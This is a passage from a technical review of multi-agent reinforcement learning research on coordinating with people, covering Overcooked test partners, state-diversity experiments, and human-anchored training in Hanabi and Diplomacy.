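The two live rankings also conflict. COLE came fourth of five with people in one trial and first of four in the other, and the rankings have a correlation of −0.8 for the four agents that both trials tested in Counter Circuit. Some of this disagreement is probably noise from a trial with 31 people, and some must come from differences between agents that share a name. No proxy can match results with people more reliably than live trials match each other, so part of the mismatch in the table doesn't come from errors in the proxies.

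### What proxies leave out, and why researchers use them anyway

An agent's score with a human proxy depends on how well the proxy plays, and that varies from one laboratory to the next. The 2019 clones played much worse than people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. But in Biswas and colleagues' trial, every agent scored higher with the proxy than with people in those two kitchens, usually by a factor of three or four. Nearly two thirds of the participants in that trial had never played Overcooked.

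Proxies also miss much of the variety in human play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* found that clones didn't cover the ways people divide the work. In the card game Hanabi, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) found that clones kept the common conventions people share with AI agents but lost the rarer habits that set people apart. Ranking agents by how well they play with one proxy therefore shows only which agent suits that proxy.

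Despite these criticisms, there are practical reasons to test with simulated partners. Wang and colleagues typically ran 5,000 simulated games to test one training method in one layout (20 partners, 50 games with each, five training runs). Their live study had 145 games per agent and layout, and they paid each participant about 59 yuan. Tuning an agent through dozens of versions with live players alone would be impractical. A simulated partner's policy is also fixed, so it doesn't improve with practice during testing, and other laboratories can repeat the test with the same partner.

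These advantages belong to any frozen test partner, though, and a clone is only one way to get one.

### Choosing test partners by the response they need

Wang and colleagues built their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, to produce varied test partners without human recordings. It works in three steps:

1. Train pairs as HSP does, with one player following a randomly drawn reward and the other the ordinary one. Here the random reward combines the ordinary reward for soup with weights on up to three kitchen events, so taking an onion from the dispenser might earn 10 points or cost 20. The first player becomes a candidate test partner, and the second is its approximate best response. Discard candidates that can't deliver a soup even with their best response.
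2. From up to 194 candidates, choose a small set whose best responses differ as much as possible.
3. Add earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners, from the stage of training when a pair with the best response scored about half as much.

The second step compares best responses because partners can behave differently and still need the same help, like two partners who carry onions along different paths. ZSC-Eval describes each best response i by a vector θᵢ of how often it triggers each event in a game. It then builds a matrix K with entries Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ·θⱼ and uses its determinant to measure the diversity of a set of best responses.

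Suppose the only events are putting onions in pots and serving soups. Two best responses that each serve 8 soups and pot no onions both have θ = (0, 8). Every entry of K is 64, and the determinant is 64 × 64 − 64 × 64 = 0, so the second partner adds nothing. If one response instead pots 6 onions and serves no soups, its θ is (6, 0) and the determinant is 36 × 64 = 2,304.

ZSC-Eval also replaces the average score with one that accounts for each partner's skill. It divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of the best response to that partner, then averages the middle half of these ratios. Suppose an agent can score at most 100 points with a clumsy partner and 200 with a skilled one. An agent that scores 90 and 60 with them has the same average as one that scores 50 and 100. The first agent's ratios are 0.9 and 0.3, which shows that it does poorly with the skilled partner, while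 the second agent's are both 0.5. With this measure, Wang and colleagues found that current methods do worse with skilled partners than with moderate ones.

Rankings from ZSC-Eval correlated with the live rankings at 0.9 in Coordination Ring and 1.0 in Counter Circuit. The human proxy also reached 0.9 in Coordination Ring, so ZSC-Eval did better only in Counter Circuit. Newly trained self-play agents were the worst test partners, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 in the same two kitchens. Cross-play scores may also be poor predictors of results with people, since they too come from play between artificial agents. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) plans a live study to test whether cross-play rankings hold with people.

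ZSC-Eval has a bias similar to the one that favors clone-trained agents. It favors HSP agents, which train with partners made in nearly the same way as the test partners. HSP ranked first in 48 percent of the toolkit's comparisons, more than any other method. People also ranked HSP first in Counter Circuit, so its lead isn't just a result of this bias, but in Coordination Ring they ranked it one place lower than the toolkit did. The designers also have to choose the list of events by hand, and they acknowledge that no list covers everything a real partner might do.

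### Who did the work

Even with better test partners, a shared score doesn't show who earned it, and live trials have the same problem. Biswas and colleagues argue that this matters most in kitchens such as Counter Circuit, where one cook can make soup alone. In Forced Coordination, the two cooks have to work together to make soup.

Their measure counts handovers, which are pairs of actions in which one player's action makes the other's possible, such as putting an onion on the counter and picking it up. They use STRIPS, a formal language for planning problems, to describe each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. A handover is constructive if the object ends up serving the goal and the players haven't simply passed it back and forth.

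When agents played Counter Circuit with copies of themselves, COLE and HSP both averaged 120 points, but COLE made 10.2 constructive handovers per game and HSP made 1.8. When the agents played with people in that kitchen, all four averaged fewer than two constructive handovers per game. People often began a handover, but the agents failed to take up 70 to 98 percent of these attempts, depending on the agent.

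The researchers also paired the agents with a scripted cook that only put onions on the counter. HSP and FCP scored zero with it, although either could have cooked alone. This looks more like the breakdowns Gessler and colleagues saw when they put plates on the counters than like a refusal to cooperate.

With people, the correlation between score and constructive handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that score is a reliable sign of cooperation only where the task requires it. But the 0.81 largely follows from the scoring, because every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which makes four handovers per 20 points. All four agents' average handover counts with people are within 0.15 of their average score divided by five, so counting handovers there adds almost no information beyond the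 score.

In Counter Circuit, counting handovers adds information but misses some kinds of good teamwork. Two cooks can work well together without any handovers if they circle in the same direction and never block each other.

Kang and colleagues counted similar events in their live games. Averaged over five kitchens, E3T made more deliveries per game than MEP (2.6 versus 2.1) but received far fewer items from its partner (0.7 versus 1.9). The state-blocking agent ranked first on both measures.

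Biswas and colleagues also added 0.3 times the number of constructive handovers to the training reward. In preliminary simulations with FCP, MEP and HSP, handovers increased and the task score stayed about the same. They haven't tested these agents with people, some of whom may prefer fewer handovers.

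## Tests of what causes the improvement

A clone-trained agent usually plays better with people than a self-play agent does, but a clone differs from a copy of the agent in two ways. It acts more like a person, and it is more erratic, so the agent ends up in states that two copies would never reach together. Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that only the extra states matter. If so, an equally erratic partner that played nothing like a person would train the agent just as well, and researchers wouldn't need to record human games.

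The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a single game, and training with a clone gives the agent practice relevant to both. Suppose a self-play agent carries an onion clockwise round Coordination Ring and meets a person coming the other way. It may fail because it has never faced another cook in a corridor, in which case any practice with face-offs would help, or because it expects the other cook to back up, in which case it needs to learn how often people do that.

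Carroll and colleagues thought the state explanation unlikely because their population-based agents and the planner that assumed an optimal partner also did badly with the human proxy. The population result is weak evidence because the population was so small and uniform. The planner is better evidence because it can handle any state. Its poor score shows that a wrong expectation about the partner can lower scores even when no state is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show how much of the learning agents' drop in score came from such an expectation.

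They also conceded that reinforcement learning on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss, and proposed testing this by training one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens. Such an agent could not rely on a routine that suits a single map, so self-play might push it towards the general habits that people use.

### Unit tests for unusual states and partners

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott and colleagues borrowed a technique from software engineering, where programmers write down an unusual input and the output they expect. Each of their tests puts an agent in a hand-built kitchen situation in which the right move is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent makes it in time. There are ten kinds of test in three groups:

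- In state tests, the right move doesn't depend on the partner. Somebody has left a finished soup on a counter, for example, or the agent is holding an object it can't use.
- In partner tests, it does. The agent may be standing in its partner's way, or holding the same item as a partner who is closer to using it.
- In memory tests, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over its jobs.

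The researchers turned to these tests after trying games with people, where differences between players hid the differences between agents. They used four new kitchens, including one with a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time. Every agent they trained had a network with memory, and none passed more than 65 percent of the tests. A scripted cook passed 86 percent of the state tests, 95 percent of the partner tests and 75 percent of the memory tests. It had no real memory, so the memory tests don't isolate memory as cleanly as their name suggests.

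That scripted cook is a theory-of-mind agent, which lists the open jobs, picks one and walks to it. Its settings control how often it pauses, how readily it steps aside and whether it considers what its partner is doing. With settings fitted to human games, these agents passed 81 percent of the state tests, compared with 21 percent for the clones. Average scores were close, at 77.7 for the agents and 71.8 for the clones. A clone can therefore score nearly as well on average and still fail in particular situations, such as when a plate is in the wrong place.

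The most informative comparison kept the training partner the same but started each training game from a state that people had reached in recorded play, instead of the usual opening position. Averaged over the four kitchens, this change raised the pass rate on nearly every group of tests. But the average score with a set of 20 simulated partners stayed level for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with theory-of-mind partners. Someone looking only at the average score would have concluded that the new starting states were useless or harmful.

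Because the partner didn't change, the gain in robustness must have come from the starting states. Knott and colleagues also found that agents trained with one theory-of-mind partner did better on state tests than agents trained with one clone, but this advantage disappeared when both kinds started from human-visited states. Presumably the theory-of-mind partner had helped mainly by leading the agent into more states. The experiment still used human data, since the starting states came from people, and it had no self-play agents for comparison.

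More variety among training partners did not always help. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved pass rates and the average score, although the clones differed only in their random seeds. Training with 20 theory-of-mind agents, a much more varied group, made no difference or made things worse. The researchers suspect that so much variety made the learning problem too hard, and they call their conclusions about training methods preliminary. Larger theory-of-mind populations did slowly improve every measure, up to 500 agents, the largest size they tried.

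A mixture of ten clones and ten theory-of-mind agents gave the best average score, but its pass rates were about the same as for 20 clones. The 20 simulated test partners were also the same kind of mixture, and the whole gain in score came from the kitchen with the narrow corridor.

Agents trained in 2026 still fail tests of this sort. Teiletche and colleagues paired agents with a scripted cook that fills pots but never starts them, in a version of the game where a player must start each pot. The self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started a pot, so it never had any soup to serve. With a scripted cook that did start the pots, the same agent delivered 5.6 soups per game. The agent trained with their generated population did slightly better with the first cook, delivering 0.7 soups. An agent could learn the missing step from a training partner that does less or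 from games that begin with a full pot that hasn't been started, so this failure fits either explanation.

### The button game and a shared pool of states

Gessler and colleagues distinguish three reasons why agents from different training runs may play badly together. Training may have settled on a poor routine, the agents may have good routines that break down in unfamiliar states, or their conventions may really be incompatible. Their button game shows how easily the second problem can be mistaken for the third.

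Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Button a lights bulb 2a if the animal is a cat and bulb 2a + 1 if it is a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, so Alice and Bob don't need to agree on which button she presses.

Ten pairs trained by self-play failed when the researchers swapped partners between pairs. If Alice always presses button 3 in training, Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7, so he hasn't learned what to do when a new Alice lights bulb 2. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice. The random Alice resembles none of the others, so in this game Bob needs only an erratic training partner. But the designers built the game so that no convention would matter, and the result doesn't show that Overcooked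 works the same way.

To find out, they trained ten agents in each of the five original kitchens as follows:

1. Pair the ten agents in every combination and let them play some games.
2. Save every tenth state from these games in a shared pool.
3. Train each agent by self-play, starting every game from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. Repeat this ten times, with the same total amount of training as ordinary self-play.

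Two different agents never train together, so they can't agree on a convention by practicing. The method changed the scores as follows:

| Layout | Gap between self-play and cross-play, ordinary training | Gap with the shared pool | Cross-play as a share of self-play, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 | 99% → 98% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 | 100% → 100% |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 | 45% → 74% |
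| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 | 69% → 97% |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 | 36% → 76% |

In the last three kitchens, some pairs of ordinary agents failed completely, but no pairs of agents trained with the pool did. Agents trained with the pool also scored higher when paired with copies of themselves, rising from 214 to 269 in Coordination Ring and from 163 to 184 in Counter Circuit, so the extra states improved the agents' cooking as well as their coordination with other partners.

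These numbers are good evidence for the state explanation, though the test has a weakness. The ten agents that filled the pool were also the test partners, so each agent practised from positions that its future partners helped to create. The shared pool may also have led the ten agents to develop similar habits. Adding an eleventh agent that contributed nothing to the pool would make the test stricter.

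### Is Overcooked too easy to measure coordination?

Gessler and colleagues consider Overcooked a poor test of coordination with strangers, partly because both cooks see the whole kitchen. Each can therefore work out a good joint plan from the current state and start on its own part, and the two fail only if their plans clash immediately.

Their results fully support this in only one of the three difficult kitchens, Forced Coordination. More than half of the original gap remains in Coordination Ring and about two fifths in Counter Circuit. These are the two kitchens where cooks can travel in opposite directions, and their plans can keep clashing for as long as each expects the other to reverse. Some of the remaining gap may come from states the pool missed and some from conventions, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

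Cross-play between AI agents also poorly predicts which kitchens are hard with people. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the cross-play gap was almost zero before any change to training. Yet Carroll and colleagues' planner lost many points there with the slower human proxy. People also scored more with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent in Cramped Room and in one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages. Independent self-play agents are all fast, so pairing them doesn't test whether they can work with a slow partner.

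The gaps also vary between laboratories. Kang and colleagues trained ten self-play agents with the same learning algorithm and software library as the agents in the table above, but found gaps of 66 in Cramped Room, 246 in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination and 126 in Counter Circuit. Part of the reason may be that their agents' networks had memory and those in the table didn't. How hard a kitchen is for agents that haven't trained together therefore depends on the agents as well as the map.

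Gessler and colleagues' result should still worry anyone whose only evidence for a new training method is cross-play in Overcooked, since the method may only have shown its agents more states. The result is much weaker evidence about what people need from a partner.

### Kitchens where more states are not enough

In the same study, the researchers built a harder version of the game, OvercookedV2. Agents see only the squares near them, the required recipe changes at random, and in the new kitchens only one cook can see which recipe is wanted. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one can cost 20. There are three types of new kitchen, each in a simple and a larger form:

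- Grounded Coordination has a button that reveals the recipe to anyone nearby, but pressing it costs points. Two copies can save the cost with a private code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code while they play.
- Demo Cook has neither. The cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

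The table gives the cross-play scores of three training methods:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with shared pool | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | −12 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 13 |

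Agents trained with the shared pool scored between 137 and 192 when paired with their own copies. Two strangers who stood still would score 0, so agents with negative scores did worse than if they had not moved, typically because one of them kept delivering the wrong soup. The pool helped most in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where an onion in the pot means that the recipe needs onions, whoever put it there. It helped little where players must agree on what a signal means before they can use it.

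FCP did best in the first four kitchens, but its agents scored only 22 to 95 even when paired with copies of themselves. The researchers think a larger partner population would help. A person in these kitchens would bring signaling habits learned elsewhere. An agent could learn those habits from recordings of people, but the study used no human data.

Other researchers have started to use the harder game. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) bases its tests on OvercookedV2 and lets each agent see only the 5 × 5 grid of squares around it.

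### Changing the kitchen every game

Jha and colleagues ran something very close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains one agent by self-play and gives it a new kitchen m in every game:

maximize E[ J(π, π; m) ], with m drawn from the set of kitchens

A program makes each kitchen by keeping only the walls of one of the five original layouts. It places one onion pile, plate pile, pot and serving counter where a cook can reach them, then adds a second set at random. It also picks the cooks' starting positions and rotates half the kitchens 90 degrees. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Training took 3 billion steps, which the software can run in five hours on one graphics processor. The five original layouts, which are used for testing, never appear in training, but their walls do, so the test kitchens aren't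 entirely new.

Averaged over those five layouts, the agents scored 130.5 in cross-play, more than self-play, FCP or E3T agents that had trained in the test kitchen. On 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T agents scored zero. Practising with many partners in one kitchen had apparently taught them to move around that kitchen but not to make soup in a new one.

High cross-play scores could also arise if every run happened to learn the same convention, such as always going clockwise. The researchers therefore paired agents from different training methods and treated the choice of method as a game in its own right. Let A be the table of scores that pairs of methods earn together and xᵢ the share of players who use method i. In the standard model of such a population, that share changes at the rate

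xᵢ · [ (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax ]

which is positive when method i scores above the population's average. In both the original and the generated kitchens, the population moved towards cross-environment training or a version of it with extra practice in one kitchen.

This is the strongest evidence for the view that an agent needs neither human data nor varied partners. Training in varied kitchens can help in two ways, however, and the experiment doesn't show which matters more. It adds states, which can prepare the agent for odd positions. It can also remove private conventions, because a rule like "red goes up" stops working when the goal squares move, and the agent has to find one that works everywhere.

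The cross-environment agent coordinated less well when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares to their Dual Destination game, which let players succeed in four ways instead of two. Its cross-play score on the fixed grid fell from 0.931 to 0.404, but it still beat an agent trained with a varied population (0.251) and a self-play agent (0.083).

They also made the partner erratic, which bears directly on the rival explanation of the clone's benefit. When half of the partner's policy consisted of random moves, as in E3T, the average cross-play score in the original kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2 with the same training budget. Agents trained this way earned about half as much reward during training as the others, and the researchers suspect that random partners in changing kitchens need bigger networks and longer training.

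### Adding varied partners to varied kitchens

Zhang and colleagues got partner variety to work with map variety. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several agents by self-play on generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late checkpoints, as FCP does. Six of these agents, with their checkpoints, become the frozen partners of a new agent, which also meets a different kitchen every game. Its network summarizes the game so far in a list of numbers z, and training adds a penalty for predicting the next state badly:

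L = −log p(sₜ₊₁ | z, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's own move, so the network has to anticipate the partner's move from z.

One of their results shows a limit to what changing the map can achieve. In the small game where two players must meet at one of two goals, agents trained by self-play on varied maps handled new maps well but did much worse with new partners. This can happen when two rules, such as "take the left-hand goal" and "take the upper goal", both work on every map, so that moving the goals never favors one over the other. Two strangers who follow different rules choose the same goal on about half the maps. In Dual Destination, by contrast, the players need different squares, and on most random grids the distances suggest who should go where.

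Conventions also persisted in Overcooked among agents trained on varied kitchens. When the researchers placed these agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much agents within a population differed in their action choices in the same states. It averaged 0.30 for the agents trained on varied kitchens, about the same as the 0.31 for an FCP population trained in a single kitchen.

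In cross-play, the new agent had a higher average score than self-play, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and cross-environment training on the five original layouts, though it hadn't trained on any of them. It also beat cross-environment training on 100 new kitchens. Familiarity with more states can't be the whole reason, because the agent acted differently in the same state with different partners. In one position in Coordination Ring, the nearest pot held one onion and another pot held two. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to do the rest. With a beginner, it tended to go to the fuller pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

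To check that such cases weren't isolated, Zhang and colleagues compared the agent's action probabilities in a state s with partners at each training stage z:

I = (1/3) Σ_z KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s) )

where π̄ is the average over the three stages, and I is zero if the agent ignores the difference between partners. It was larger than chance for all eight agents in all five kitchens. The measure doesn't show how many points the adjustment earned.

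### Partners that have to take a detour

Kang and colleagues create varied partners without changing the kitchen or recording anybody. Their method, state blocking, picks a state s̃ from earlier games and charges the partner for coming near it. The partner's reward becomes

R̃ = R − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

where s′ is the state it reaches, α sets the size of the charge and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that loses points near the upper path in Counter Circuit learns to use another route. The main agent plays half its training games with such partners and half with copies of itself, and earns the ordinary reward in both.

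Blocking the only plate dispenser would produce a useless partner, so the method estimates ΔV, how much blocking a state lowers the expected score, and draws states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). At β = 1, it draws a state with ΔV = 1 about seven times as often as one with ΔV = 3.

State blocking helped most clearly in a game where four agents on a small grid have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 with partners they had not trained with. With state blocking, the two scores were 982 and 957. State blocking also had the highest cross-play score in every Overcooked kitchen. In Coordination Ring it scored 316, and the next best method scored 175. However, Kang and colleagues tuned α and the number of blocked states for each kitchen, and most of the other methods had only 30 million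 training steps, so those methods may have scored below their best.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time in Counter Circuit:

| Version | Cross-play score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 168 |
| Without predicting the partner's action | 142 |
| Charge only for the exact blocked state | 123 |
| Blocked states drawn with equal probability | 119 |
| Without copies of itself as partners | 69 |
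| Without partners that avoid blocked states | 38 |

Without those partners, the method is close to E3T, and the last row matches E3T's score. Comparing E3T with plain self-play roughly shows how much an erratic partner helps. In cross-play, E3T scored 98 to self-play's 41 in Coordination Ring and 105 to 10 in Forced Coordination, but only 38 to 32 in Counter Circuit, and it scored lower than self-play in Cramped Room, 165 to 187. Random moves helped in some kitchens, but partners that took sensible detours helped far more. An erratic clone may therefore be useful partly because it also cooks competently and takes its own routes.

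State blocking can't separate the effect of new states from the effect of a different convention, because a partner that takes a detour introduces both. It does show that high cross-play scores require neither human data nor a range of kitchens.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 trained an agent with a clone, so none could measure what a clone adds once the agent has seen enough states. A direct test would vary the training partner and the starting states separately. The partners would be a copy of the agent, a clone, and an artificial cook built without human data but adjusted to pause as often, score as much and visit as many different states as the clone. Researchers would train two agents with each partner, one from the ordinary starting position and one from a varied pool of states. The pool should come from artificial agents,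 because states from recorded games are themselves human data.

All six agents would then play with people. The two explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | If only states matter | If only resemblance to people matters |
|---|---|---|
| Clone against matched artificial cook, ordinary starts | No difference | Clone better |
| Clone against matched artificial cook, varied starts | No difference | Clone better |
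| Own copy, varied starts against ordinary starts | Varied starts better | No difference |

If human-like behavior and a variety of states both matter, training with the clone should still work better than training with the artificial cook, and varied starts should also help the agent trained with its own copy. Matching the cook to the clone would be the hard part, because two partners can visit the same number of states without visiting the same ones.

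The tests don't need many players. Suppose each person plays with every agent, and the difference between a person's scores with two agents has a standard deviation of 40 points, or two soups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 20 points at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test needs about (2.8 × 40 / 20)² ≈ 31 people per kitchen, slightly fewer than Zhang and colleagues had in their trial. Testing whether the clone's lead shrinks when the starts are varied needs about twice as many.

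## Human data in Hanabi, Diplomacy and driving

Besides serving as the agent's partner in training or tests, the clone can act as an *anchor*. The agent then trains by self-play, with a penalty for behavior that drifts from the clone's.

None of the Overcooked trials with live players included an agent trained this way, so the evidence comes from the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simulated driving. Hanabi and Diplomacy also have far more recorded play than Overcooked, by people who play for their own reasons and have developed conventions over years.

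### Reward minus a penalty

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used such a penalty in planning, and later studies added it to reinforcement learning. If τ is the cloned policy and π the agent's, the agent maximizes

J(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

and the penalty applies in every state the agent visits. The KL divergence is 0 if the agent acts exactly like the clone, and it grows as the agent puts more probability on actions the clone rarely takes. The weight λ sets how many points the agent will give up to stay close. At λ = 0 the anchor has no effect. At a very large λ the agent simply copies the clone, mistakes included.

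In a single state, the best policy has a simple form. Let Q(a) be the points the agent expects after action a. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

Suppose the agent is leaving a corner of Coordination Ring. The clone goes clockwise 80 percent of the time. The agent expects 20 points from going clockwise and 22 from going anticlockwise:

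| Weight λ | Probability that the agent goes clockwise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 80% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 0.1 | practically 0% |

If both directions were worth 20 points, the agent would go clockwise 80 percent of the time at every λ above zero. A version that always takes the action with the highest Q(a) + λ ln τ(a) would go clockwise every time. With a small λ, the agent can therefore follow human convention when the actions are worth the same, and still depart from the clone when another action is worth many more points.

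If the clone gave every action the same probability, the formula would reduce to the Boltzmann model of a noisily optimal person, with β = 1/λ. Anchoring to the clone adds people's habits to that model.

Some later studies instead use KL(τ ‖ π), which penalizes the agent for giving low probability to actions people take, rather than for taking actions people avoid. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little in their experiments.

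Staying close to human play doesn't have to lower an agent's score. In Diplomacy, anchored search with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders more accurately. The opponents in these games were clones, which favors an agent that plans for human-like play.

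### Hanabi: hints that need a shared code

Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so a clash between their conventions can go unnoticed until it has done damage, whereas Overcooked players with different conventions soon notice because their cooks collide.

Suppose the first hint of a Hanabi game tells a player that one of their cards is red. Only 1s are playable at this point, and three of the ten red cards are 1s. Taken literally, the hint gives the card about a 30 percent chance of being playable. If both players follow the convention that a hint means "play this", the chance is 100 percent. If the partner meant "keep this", playing it will probably lose the team one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero.

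Two years after Other-Play, which used no human data, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. The clone predicted 64 percent of moves in unseen games. They worried that it was weaker than strong players and that a best response would exploit its errors. Their method has three steps:

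1. Build a better human model. Copies of the clone play 250,000 games, each using anchored search to compare possible moves before acting. The weight λ varies between players, so that high weights imitate average players and low weights imitate stronger ones. A new model then learns from these games, with λ as an extra input.
2. Train a best response to the new model by reinforcement learning, anchored to the original clone with a small weight of 0.1. This mainly decides between moves of nearly equal value.
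3. In games with people, run anchored search on top of the best response. The weight is high enough that the agent departs from its trained policy mostly to avoid serious mistakes.

They compared this agent with a clone-trained agent that had no anchor. In one trial, 56 people each played with both agents and with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which partner was which. The table gives average scores out of 25. The first column also includes two newcomers.

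| Partner | All 56 players | 17 beginners | 23 intermediate players | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Clone-trained agent | 16.7 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Three-step agent | 17.2 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent did better than the human experts. Its lead is 2.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two averages are independent, so it could be due to chance. The two agents scored about the same. Experts did best with other experts, who are likely to share their conventions.

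In another trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the three-step agent and reached the full 25 in 32 percent of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23 percent with the clone-trained agent. The reported p-values are .097 for the difference in scores and .058 for the difference in perfect games. Judging by the published standard errors, these come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about .19 and .11. Any gain from the anchor here is small compared with what the clone-trained agent already achieves using a clone trained on 235,000 games.

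### Anchored clones as test partners

The anchor makes a larger difference to the clones themselves. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cloned players from the website hanab.live, where people combine a published set of techniques called the H-group conventions. They had 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They then continued training each clone by self-play, anchored to its original version, and used the results as human proxies:

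| Proxy | Games with a score of zero, plain clone | Games with a score of zero, after anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, A | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| Two players, B | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| Three players, A | 75.8% | 0.34% |
| Three players, B | 66.0% | 0.20% |

A clone tends to lose all its lives when it reaches an unfamiliar position, and self-play gives it practice in such positions. After self-play, both two-player proxies predicted 63 percent of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their respective clones. The proxies gave hints on about the same share of turns as the human players.

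The challenge publishes only 1,858 two-player games, to encourage methods that need little data. The average scores with the two-player proxies include two reference points that used the whole collection:

| Agent | Human games used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies with copies of themselves | about 101,000 | 22.8 |
| Clone-trained | about 101,000 | 22.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.0 |
| Clone-trained | 1,858 | 19.4 |
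| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.9 |
| Anchored self-play | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 |
| Plain clone | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Off-Belief Learning trains agents in levels, starting with one that takes hints only at their literal meaning. It beat every method that used the small dataset, even though the proxies used as test partners were trained on human data. The agent trained with a human clone did better than Off-Belief Learning when the clone had about 54 times as many games to learn from, but that clone and the proxies learned from the same collection. A clone trained on a small set of human games was also more useful as a training partner than as an anchor.

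In three-player games, the best agent without access to the full collection was DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training in Hanabi. With a description of the H-group conventions in its prompt, it scored 14.6, slightly ahead of anchored self-play at 14.0, but it played only 100 games while the others played 1,000. Dizdarević and colleagues haven't tested their proxies with people.

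### Diplomacy: allies who are also rivals

Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players can hardly succeed alone, because they need others to support their attacks. All players write their orders at the same time, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so two allies who choose different targets gain nothing, even if each has planned well. If a game ends in a draw, players score in proportion to the square of the number of centers they hold. Equally good players average one seventh of the points, or 14.3 percent.

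Researchers first focused on "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to imitate human play using more than 150,000 human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play.

In a two-player version, which is purely competitive, DORA averaged 87 percent over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, it scored only 11 percent when playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent that plans with models learned from human games. One SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored 1.1 percent. DORA also did poorly with copies of itself from a different training run. When one copy from each of two runs played with six copies from the other, the single copies scored 7.5 percent and 3.2 percent. The game trees predict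 this failure for self-play, and here it occurs in a game where players cooperate only some of the time.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced DORA's planning with an anchored version and called the new agent Diplodocus. The method uses separate weights for the agent and for the players it expects to meet, and this puts several earlier methods on one scale:

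| Agent's weight | Other players' weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Self-play |
| Very large | Any | The clone itself |
| 0 | Very large | Clone-trained agent |
| Small | A mixture of small and large | Diplodocus |

Diplodocus thus models people as playing roughly as the recordings suggest but without the clone's worst blunders. Before each move, it samples up to 30 likely actions for every player and repeatedly adjusts their probabilities using a version of the formula above. It then chooses its own action, giving very little weight to playing like people except in the opening, where the weight is larger.

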